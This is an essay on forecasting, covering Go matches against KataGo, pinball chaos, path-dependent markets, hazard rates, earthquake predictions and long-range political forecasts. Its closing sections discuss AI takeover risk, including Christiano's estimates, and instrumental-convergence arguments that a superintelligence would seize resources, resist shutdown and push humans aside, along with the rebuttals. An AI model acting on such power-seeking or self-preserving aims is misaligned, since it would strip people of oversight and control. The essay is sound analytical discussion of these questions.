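In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top professional, beat KataGo two games to one. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to call Shin the first human to defeat it.

The match conditions favored Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds for each move after that.

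Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he opened with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that he had thought at one point he was losing. He won the third by 11.5 points, and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights.

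Neither newspaper's account of Shin's strategy includes a trick like the ring attack. Shin had a head start and tried to give the stronger player fewer decisive chances to overcome it. Three games are too few to tell how often this would work. But they show that "KataGo is stronger than any human" and "KataGo will win this match" are different claims, and that whether the second is true depends on the handicap and the time limits.

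### Pinball

Chess and Go have no chance events, so we can't learn from them what happens when the path is physically unpredictable. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts used pinball to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. A pinball bounces off round bumpers, and each bounce magnifies any error in our estimate of where it is going. Heninger calculated that even a player who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom couldn't predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. He concluded that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently, and that skill is therefore limited.

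If each bounce multiplies the measurement error by five, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only a little over four bounces. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to 1.25 centimetres after three bounces, and an error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that none of this limits the score. Heninger had acknowledged in a footnote that professionals score consistently. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. According to Gwern, experts can keep this up for days and stop mainly because they get tired. If so, the number of bounces players can predict is almost no guide to how many points they can score.

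The reason is that a player can act again before the errors grow large. If the ball returns to a flipper after two bounces, an error of a tenth of a millimetre has grown to only 2.5 millimetres, and catching the ball removes most of it. Gwern argues more generally that quick reactions can make up for poor predictions. Where a system is very sensitive to small disturbances, a small push at the right moment can also have a large effect. He adds that someone who needed a high score could open the machine and reprogram it.

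Heninger is right that the ball's path is unpredictable, and Gwern is right that this doesn't by itself limit the score. But Gwern's reply depends on the player having flippers and the table having ramps that return the ball. If players could only launch the ball and watch it fall through a field of pins, the best player would do little better than a beginner, because chaos would limit skill in the way Heninger describes.

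A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* had used pinball to make a different objection. We can predict that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom but not its path, so the commenter asked whether gravity is a genius. Another commenter answered that the chances of bouncing left or right at each bumper are enough to predict where the ball will end up, but that to predict Kasparov's win, we need to know that he is trying to win as well as having guesses about each move. A third pointed out that if someone is playing, we should expect the ball to stay out of the hole for longer.

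In pinball, it is much easier to predict that an expert will beat a beginner than to predict the expert's score. Suppose the expert loses the ball on 1% of shots and the beginner on 10%, with each shot independent of the last. The expert averages 100 shots per ball, but the standard deviation is also about 100, so the score from any one ball is hard to predict. Yet the expert gets more shots than the beginner on about 91% of single balls and in about 99% of three-ball games.

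## Path dependence: keyboards, technologies and hit songs

A skilled pinball player can correct an accident before it grows, but in some processes accidents grow by themselves because each success makes the next one more likely. Economists call these processes path dependent, meaning that early, often accidental, events determine which of several end states they reach.

The simplest example is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya used in the 1920s to model, among other things, the spread of disease. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the next ball is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

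We can run two urns that differ only in their first draw. For the later draws, both urns use the same random numbers, which we take from successive pairs of decimal digits of √2 (41, 42, 13, 56 and so on). We count a draw as red if the number is below the percentage of red balls in that urn.

| Balls drawn | Red share if the first ball is red | Red share if the first ball is blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
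| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 86% | 29% |
| 10 | 92% | 33% |
| 20 | 95% | 27% |

The second draw, 41, is red in the first urn and blue in the second, which moves their red shares further apart. After 20 draws each urn holds 22 balls, and one more ball changes the red share by at most about 4 percentage points. After 1,000 draws, it changes the share by less than a tenth of a point.

Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the main result that the red share is certain to settle, and that every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. We can see why from the first three draws. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so do the other two orders with two reds, so the chance of exactly two reds is 1/4. The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. By symmetry, so are the chances of one red and of none. For any number of draws,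 every possible number of reds is equally likely.

In Pólya's urn, the first n draws account for a fraction n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, so the first draw accounts for a third of it and the first ten for 83%. A forecaster knows from the beginning that the share will settle but has no idea where, and can make a good guess after watching a few draws. By contrast, the starting state soon stops mattering in the Ehrenfest urn, where a fuller box is more likely to lose a molecule.

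### Two competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, applied similar reasoning to markets. He published the model in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and keep whatever they choose. Half the customers, called R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, S-types, prefer B. The value of a technology also depends on how many people already use it.

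Suppose each customer choosing between technologies A and B values the one they prefer at 100 and the other at 55, and each existing user of a technology adds 10 to its value. While A and B have similar numbers of users, everyone chooses the one they prefer. But if A gets five users ahead, its extra 50 in value outweighs the 45-point preference of customers who prefer B. From then on every new customer chooses A and its lead can only grow, which Arthur calls lock-in.

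Until one technology gets five users ahead, each new customer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so the lead behaves like a running count of heads minus tails. One technology is certain to get five ahead eventually, which takes 25 customers on average. Each has a 50% chance of winning at the start. If A gets three users ahead, its chance rises to 80%, because it is then two steps from winning and eight from losing.

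Arthur compared this case, called increasing returns, with two others. Under constant returns, the number of users makes no difference. Under diminishing returns, more users make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because the best dam sites have already been used. The table uses the same numbers as before, except that under diminishing returns each user subtracts 10.

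| Returns | What happens to the lead | A's share after 10,000 customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | It wanders like a series of coin tosses | 49–51% in about 95% of runs |
| Diminishing | It never exceeds 5 | Within 0.03 points of 50% |
| Increasing | It keeps growing once it reaches 5 | About 99.9% or about 0.1%, with equal probability |

We can predict market shares without knowing the order in which customers arrive if returns are constant or diminishing. Under increasing returns, we can predict that one technology will take almost the whole market, but which one depends on the order of the first few dozen customers. Someone who knew that order could predict the winner. Arthur defines "small events" as those outside the observer's knowledge, so the winner's predictability depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the market.

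The worse technology can win. Suppose R-types value B at only 5 instead of 55. B now needs a lead of ten before R-types choose it, while A still needs a lead of only five before S-types choose it. A is worth more on average, but by the same reasoning its chance of winning is 10/15, so B wins a third of the time.

Stronger feedback makes such upsets more common. If 60% of customers naturally prefer A, but everybody chooses a technology once it gets far enough ahead, A loses more often when the required lead is smaller.

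| Lead needed for lock-in | Average number of customers before lock-in | Chance that B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 19 | 12% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.03% |

When each user adds a lot to a technology's value, a few early customers can decide the result by giving it a small lead. When each user adds little, many customers choose by taste before any lead is large enough to sway them, and the technology that more people prefer almost always wins, just as the stronger side does in a long match. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a dissertation on technology choice, reports simulations with the same pattern, in which stronger learning effects led to earlier lock-in and more often to an inferior winner.

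### Where stronger feedback ends

In Pólya's urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals the share of reds. We can strengthen the feedback by drawing three times, putting the ball back each time, and then adding one ball of whichever colour came up more often. If the red share is x, the chance of adding a red ball is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

When 60% of the balls are red, the chance of adding another red is 64.8%, so the red share tends to rise. At 40%, the chance is 35.2%, so the share tends to fall. Pemantle shows that the share is certain to end at 0 or 100%. It cannot settle at 50%, because any departure from an even split tends to grow.

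In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski proved a general version of this result. The share settles at a point where f(x) = x and small departures shrink, and early chance events determine which one. In Pólya's original urn, f(x) = x everywhere, so nothing pushes the share in either direction and it can settle anywhere. With stronger feedback there are usually only a few stable shares, each with its own basin of attraction. In *Generic Behaviour of Strongly Reinforced Pólya Urns* (2016), Basu and Benaïm extended the result to networks of interacting urns, which for almost all parameter values are certain to settle at a stable equilibrium.

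The stable shares can differ from 0 and 100%. If we ignore the urn on 10% of turns and toss a coin to choose the new ball's colour, the red share settles at either 5.9% or 94.1%. If we toss the coin on more than a third of turns, the share can settle only at 50%, so the outcome becomes predictable again.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known real example is the keyboard whose top row of letters begins QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriters jammed when someone struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last few changes. One change put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row, so that salesmen could type the brand name quickly.

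At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival typewriters without the parts that jammed soon appeared. Some had a keyboard called the Ideal, whose middle row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival typewriters began offering QWERTY too.

David thinks Remington's keyboard became the standard because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on that keyboard. Offices had reason to buy machines their typists could use, and new typists had reason to learn the keyboard most offices had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's keyboard was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adopted the keyboard typists already knew. David compares the process to a Pólya urn with strong feedback.

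He concludes that the industry standardised on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cites a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that typists retrained on it would gain enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. An Apple advertisement claimed that the keyboard was 20–40% faster.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They pointed out that Dvorak, the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies, may have run the wartime tests himself. In a government test in the 1950s, typists needed more than 100 hours of practice on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed. With further practice, they then improved less than typists who practiced on QWERTY. Three later studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Other reviewers have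 been more favorable to Dvorak, and one estimated in 1980 that it gave a gain of 15–20% in short typing tests.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a large inefficiency creates an opportunity for profit. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, somebody should have made money by arranging it. David's answer was that employers have little reason to pay for a skill that a typist can take to another job. But this doesn't explain why so few typists retrained at their own expense, or why so few people have switched now that any computer's layout can be changed for free.

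The argument is persuasive against a 30% advantage but much weaker against a 5% one. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 5% faster saves just under six minutes a day, so they would need about four years of working days to recover 100 hours of retraining. Most people would sensibly stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak were slightly better.

Competition therefore limits how bad a locked-in winner can be, but it doesn't make the winner easier to predict. If the leading keyboards were all about equally good, knowing their quality wouldn't have helped a forecaster in 1880 choose between them. They could have predicted that typists and manufacturers would settle on one layout, but would have needed luck to pick QWERTY.

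Nuclear power raises a similar dispute. Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early, even though experts consider them inferior to other designs. But a technology improves with use, so we can't tell how good the other designs would have become with the same investment. We would have to rerun history to find out whether early events decided the result.

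### Eight histories for the same songs

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this on a small scale with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

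The two experiments had about 7,000 people each, with about 700 in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more noticeable.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

where mᵢ is the share of downloads that went to song i, and S is the number of songs. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and 0.98 if one of the 48 gets every download. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between each pair of worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs, and then averaged over the songs. If a song got 2%, 4% and 9% of the downloads in three worlds, for example, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 points, with an average of 4.7.

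Some differences between worlds would arise by chance even if nobody influenced anybody, because each world in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per song. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves of about 700 people and measured how much the halves differed.

In both experiments, all eight worlds had more inequality than the independent group, and songs' shares varied significantly more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, but comparing the two experiments is less reliable because they recruited from different parts of a website for teenagers (36% of the first group were female, and 74% of the second). People may also have clicked on songs at the top of the column just because they saw them first.

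Seeing other people's choices thus made big hits more likely while making it harder to predict which songs would become hits. The top song in one world could do much worse in another, so someone who looked at only one world might have concluded too easily that its top song was the best.

Quality still helped predict a song's success, but left much of it uncertain. Salganik and colleagues, who measured quality by how well a song did in the independent group, found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible. In an example Watts later gave, the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random.

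Here too, predictability depends on the coarse description used. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because their success could be modest or huge. Rank was least predictable for middling songs, whose shares were so close together that a few extra downloads could move a song many places.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with people of different ages, backgrounds and tastes, and got similar results. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a further test with 12,207 participants, in which the experimenters reversed the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered over time, so influence could not permanently hide a large difference in quality.

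### When one option will dominate

The forecast that something will dominate also holds only under certain conditions. In Arthur's model, two technologies can share the market if the benefits of extra users eventually run out. Differences between customers can have the same effect. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient, the other could handle more grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades. In the song experiment, known as the Music Lab, social influence made hits bigger, but no song took over the market. The experimenters expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it. Early choices in AI development could have large or small effects, depending on how strongly they reinforce themselves.

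Arthur's first example is driving, where the feedback is extremely strong because a driver who chooses the less common side of the road will crash. Anyone could have predicted that each country would settle on one side, but neither side is better, and about a third of the world's people live in countries that drive on the left.

Lock-in of this kind prevents people from switching one at a time, but they can still switch together. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right on a single day. A forecaster who expects a locked-in outcome to last therefore has to consider both whether individuals would want a change and whether anyone could coordinate one.

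## Knowing that an event will happen but not when or how

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, but physicists can't predict the moment. Swedish drivers, by contrast, knew the exact day they would switch to the other side of the road, because their government had chosen it.

The atom has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Call the rate λ and divide a period of length T into n short steps. The atom survives each step with probability 1 − λT/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−λT) as the steps get shorter, so the chance that the event has happened by time T is

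1 − e^(−λT)

A half-life of one minute means that λ is 0.693 per minute. The chance that the atom hasn't decayed after an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. Yet one such atom in 20 decays within 4.4 seconds, and one in 20 lasts longer than 4.3 minutes. An atom that has lasted ten minutes still has a 50% chance of surviving the next minute, so it isn't overdue.

Small risks add up in the same way. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) give the example of nuclear war in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If the chance were 1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 63.4% over a century and 99.3% over 500 years. They don't claim that 1% is the right figure.

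### When waiting longer isn't enough

Under the formula, any event with a constant hazard is certain to happen eventually, but many hazards fall over time. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first year, and that chance halves each year. The chance that it ever happens is only 19%. If the yearly chances are instead 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, the event has a 92% chance of happening within a century and is certain to happen eventually. Both hazards start at 10% and fall every year, so a forecaster needs to know how fast they fall.

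Another event can also happen first and prevent the predicted one. If a flood big enough to destroy an old bridge has a 2% chance of happening each year, it has a 98% chance of happening within 200 years. But if the council also has a 3% chance each year of replacing the bridge, a flood destroys the old one only about 40% of the time.

Finally, the forecaster may not know whether the event is possible. Suppose an event is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 10% chance of happening each year. After 20 years without the event, the chance that it is possible has dropped from 50% to 11%. A long wait for an event that has never happened before is therefore evidence that it may never happen, whereas a long wait for an atom of a known type to decay gives us no new information.

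### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, a village in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them averaged about 22 years and ranged from 12 to 32. There was also a physical reason to expect regularity, since plate motion pushes the two sides of the fault past each other at a steady rate. Strain should therefore build up again after each earthquake, and the hazard should rise with time.

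In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that another magnitude 6 earthquake would break the Parkfield fault segment within five years of 1988, according to CISN, California's network of earthquake-monitoring agencies. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* gives the official chance as 95% between 1987 and 1993.

That was too confident, because the series looked very regular only if one treated the 1934 earthquake as having come about ten years early. If we use all five gaps as recorded and assume that they follow a bell curve, an earthquake that hadn't come by early 1985 had only about a 60% chance of coming by the end of 1993. It had about an 8% chance of taking until at least 28 September 2004, when it came.

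| Feature | What the forecast or past earthquakes suggested | What happened in 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Parkfield segment | Parkfield segment |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Date | Within five years of 1988 | 11 years after the window closed |
| Direction of rupture | Northwest to southeast, as in 1922, 1934 and 1966 | Southeast to northwest |
| Foreshock | Magnitude 5, 17 minutes before, as in 1934 and 1966 | None |

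The missing foreshock mattered because scientists had hoped to issue a warning up to three days ahead if small earthquakes or slow movements of the fault reached certain levels. They saw no such signal in 2004. But they knew where the earthquake would happen, so they had surrounded the fault with instruments, even though their predicted date was wrong by 16 years. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* counts the recordings as a success.

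*The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the prediction was too vague, and that an earthquake fitting its general description could easily have come by chance. A rough calculation supports this. If earthquakes came at random, once every 22 years on average, there would have been a 33% chance of one between the forecast and the end of 1993, and a 59% chance of one by the time the 2004 earthquake came. The 2004 earthquake is therefore little evidence for a regular cycle.

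Official earthquake forecasts now usually cover wider areas and longer periods. The US Geological Survey gives a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region between 2014 and 2043. A constant chance of about 4.2% a year would give the same figure. The forecast combines several faults, so it could come true even if nobody knew beforehand which one would slip.

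### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Good tests of long-range forecasts are rare because the results take decades to arrive. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal. Supporters of such forecasting list old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list ones that failed badly.

Tetlock and colleagues had a better sample. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also judged how likely 40 border changes and secessions were. By 2022 the researchers could check all these forecasts.

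They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table compares the forecasters with someone who knew in advance how often such events would happen and forecast that rate for every case.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Nuclear weapons: average rate | Borders: all forecasters | Borders: average rate |
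| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew as forecasters predicted further ahead, but some of that growth would happen even if they were equally good at telling cases apart at every time range. Few countries change status in five years, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" does well.

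A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), used a measure that avoids this problem, the chance that a case where the event happened was given a higher probability than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. As the forecast horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists in nuclear weapons and from 0.93 to 0.89 for other forecasters on the same questions. On questions about borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists did no better than other forecasters.

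The follow-up discusses an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks long-range forecasts work where causes are regular. A country needs certain technology to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders need a reason to want one, while borders change in many ways that depend on local circumstances. Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* that specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical.

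Some specialists got the timing right. One wrote in 1997 that North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb, and it tested one in 2006. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers. With so few cases, one different decision in Iran could have changed the scores noticeably.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. On average, the specialists put it at 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25, 29% within 50 and 40% within 100. A constant risk of about 0.5% a year would give 5%, 12%, 23% and 40%, which is close to their answers. The other forecasters gave 13% for 10 years and 42% for 100, but at a constant risk, 13% over 10 years would become 75% over a century. They may have expected the danger to fall, or they may have underestimated how quickly risk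 accumulates, as people often do.

### Events that came late or not at all

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published a prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, about forty years later, in 1997. They were also wrong about how it would happen. They favoured programs that examined a few promising moves, as people do, but Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second.

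At the same time, they also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. That took about forty years or nearly seventy, depending on what counts as important.

Both predictions eventually came true, but we remember them partly because computers did become good at chess and mathematics. That makes them weaker evidence that outcomes are easier to predict than their dates. Other confident predictions failed. In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years, by accident, folly or madness, because enough weapons in enough countries made it a statistical matter. He was using the logic of the hazard formula without a good estimate of the hazard, and no nuclear bombs went off in that decade except in deliberate tests.

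In 1963, President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries would have nuclear weapons. In 2023, nine did. Fears like Kennedy's helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so such warnings may have made the spread of nuclear weapons less likely.

To avoid choosing only successes or only failures, we should start with a list of forecasts and check the outcome of each. Tetlock and colleagues' data allow this. Across both subjects and all three periods, forecasters rated an event more than 50% likely in 374 cases, and the event did not happen in 111 of them (30%). Specialists in nuclear weapons did best relative to others on their own subject, where 15 of their 66 such forecasts failed, compared with 37 of 83 for the rest.

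A 30% failure rate isn't bad for forecasts that were mostly well short of certainty. But the 374 forecasts aren't independent, because many people were judging the same few countries. The specialists' 25-year forecasts for Iran averaged 52% and the others' averaged 46%, and Iran never declared itself a nuclear power.

A count of this kind can't include predictions without a date. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1848 that the victory of the working class was inevitable. Someone who still believes this can say it hasn't happened yet. Open Philanthropy notes that many historical forecasts are hard to assess because they are imprecise, and a missing deadline is one of the most common kinds of imprecision.

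### Independent discovery

A discovery can look inevitable when several people make it at about the same time. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in an article on whether inventions are inevitable.

A recent case shows why even an inevitable discovery can be a surprise. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero for which every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential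 Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that OpenAI's method has an exponent proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

which eventually becomes smaller than cn for any fixed c.

The two companies announced their results on the same day, and Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that they reached them independently. If each company had had an unrelated 5% chance per year of finding a refutation, the second would have followed within a week of the first only about one time in a thousand. A common cause is much more likely. Both companies had built AI models that were very good at mathematics, and both were using them on well-known open problems. (The announcements may also have been closer together than the discoveries, since a company with a finished result has a reason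 to publish quickly once a rival does.)

So if OpenAI hadn't refuted the hypothesis that month, somebody else would have, but that doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, and 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calling the refutation the biggest surprise in 20 years. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers couldn't be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version of this hypothesis, but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. The refutation came more than ten years later, so whether he was wrong depends on what counts as the near future.

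The forecasters' main difficulty was not knowing whether the event was possible. Nobody can refute a true hypothesis, so someone who was 90% sure the hypothesis was true could put the chance of it ever being refuted at no more than 10%, however good AI became at mathematics. Two discoveries in one day show that the conditions for the discovery were in place by then, but not that people could have recognised those conditions beforehand.

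Someone who had watched AI models improve could have predicted that they would soon settle some famous open question, even without knowing which. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written a week after the refutation, Fortnow says he has "given up predicting what AI will prove next". He still expects that AI won't, on its own, settle P versus NP, the best-known question in his field.

### A warning with a date

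Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superhuman AI would lead to a world without people, but they don't say when anyone will build it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, did give a time frame. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

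Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one individual trying to stop the US military. This would be easier to recognise than many outcomes that forecasters argue about, though people might disagree about whether a gradual loss of control counted.

A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

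At a constant 10% a year, the risk over three years would be 27%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the three-year risk close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, which would require an average risk of about 21% a year. The two figures can't be combined directly because they rest on different assumptions about what the companies do. The 50% is also less certain than the figures from the interview because EconoTimes is a minor outlet.

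A forecast with a date can be scored, but one result may be only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose a reader finds Christiano's 10% and a sceptic's 1% equally credible. After a year without a takeover, the reader should still think there is a 48% chance that Christiano's figure is the better one. If "high risk" over three years means 50% and the sceptic says 3%, three years without a takeover would lower the chance that Christiano's side is right to 34%, which is a real change but not a refutation.

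How we score forecasters also matters for rare disasters. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a payment rule for earthquake forecasters. Someone who says the chance is one in ten loses about a tenth of their usual pay each time no earthquake happens. If one does happen, they pay a penalty of 2.3 units, while someone who said one in a million pays 13.8. The rule rewards honest probabilities and doesn't punish every false alarm heavily. It works only if the forecaster names a period, because otherwise there is no set day for payment.

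The timing of an event also changes what people should do about it. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now because they can't protect the algorithms from theft. He thinks fixing their security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. The companies could do this work later if the danger were thirty years away, but if at least a tenth of the risk falls within the next year, they may already be starting too late.

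## AI against humanity: is there a contest with known sides, aims and skill gap?

When we forecast a chess game, we know that there are two players, that each wants to win, and roughly how good they are. In an online discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, Matthew Barnett objected that comparing a superintelligence to Stockfish works only with added assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. He asked why building a superintelligence would mean playing a zero-sum game against it, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He also asked why all humans would form one player and all AIs another, whether the AI would want to win, and what winning would mean.

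### Would the aims conflict?

The passenger on the ride to the airport knows where the driver wants to go, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would want, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their book's website, they point out that minds that get better at prediction tend to agree, because they are all predicting the same world. Minds that get better at steering can still aim for completely different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

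*Instrumental Convergence* argues that we can forecast a conflict without knowing the AI's aim. It compares AIs to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. Whatever a superintelligence ultimately wanted, it could usually get more of it by surviving, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from building a rival. Humans use land and energy, might switch the AI off, and could build another superintelligence, so the AI would have reasons to get us out of its way even if it had nothing against us.

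The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI could harvest energy from both the sun and living things, and that living things would be worth harvesting as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. This responds to the objection that the sun gives off vastly more energy than anything on Earth contains, so an AI could leave us alone and lose very little.

This argument depends on the aim being open-ended, so that more resources always help. A driver who needs fuel doesn't need all the fuel in the country. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that many aims are more open-ended than they look. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Such an AI could always do more to protect the button. Arbital also describes a superintelligence that wants a galaxy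 full of happy beings. It too would want to move matter and energy efficiently, so an AI can seek resources without being a danger to us.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the claim that power is useful for so many goals that we should expect AIs to seek it. The argument for that claim has a gap, because something can be useful without being worth what it takes to get it. For example, most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but few of them rob banks for the money.

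"Almost any aim" is also a count of possibilities, and as we saw with chess games, a count doesn't show how likely each possibility is. Developers don't pick an AI's aims at random. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause an AI's training, test it and make changes. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's aims will be strange anyway, because training rewards behaviour and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. Which of them is right depends on what training does in practice.

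### Conflict without war

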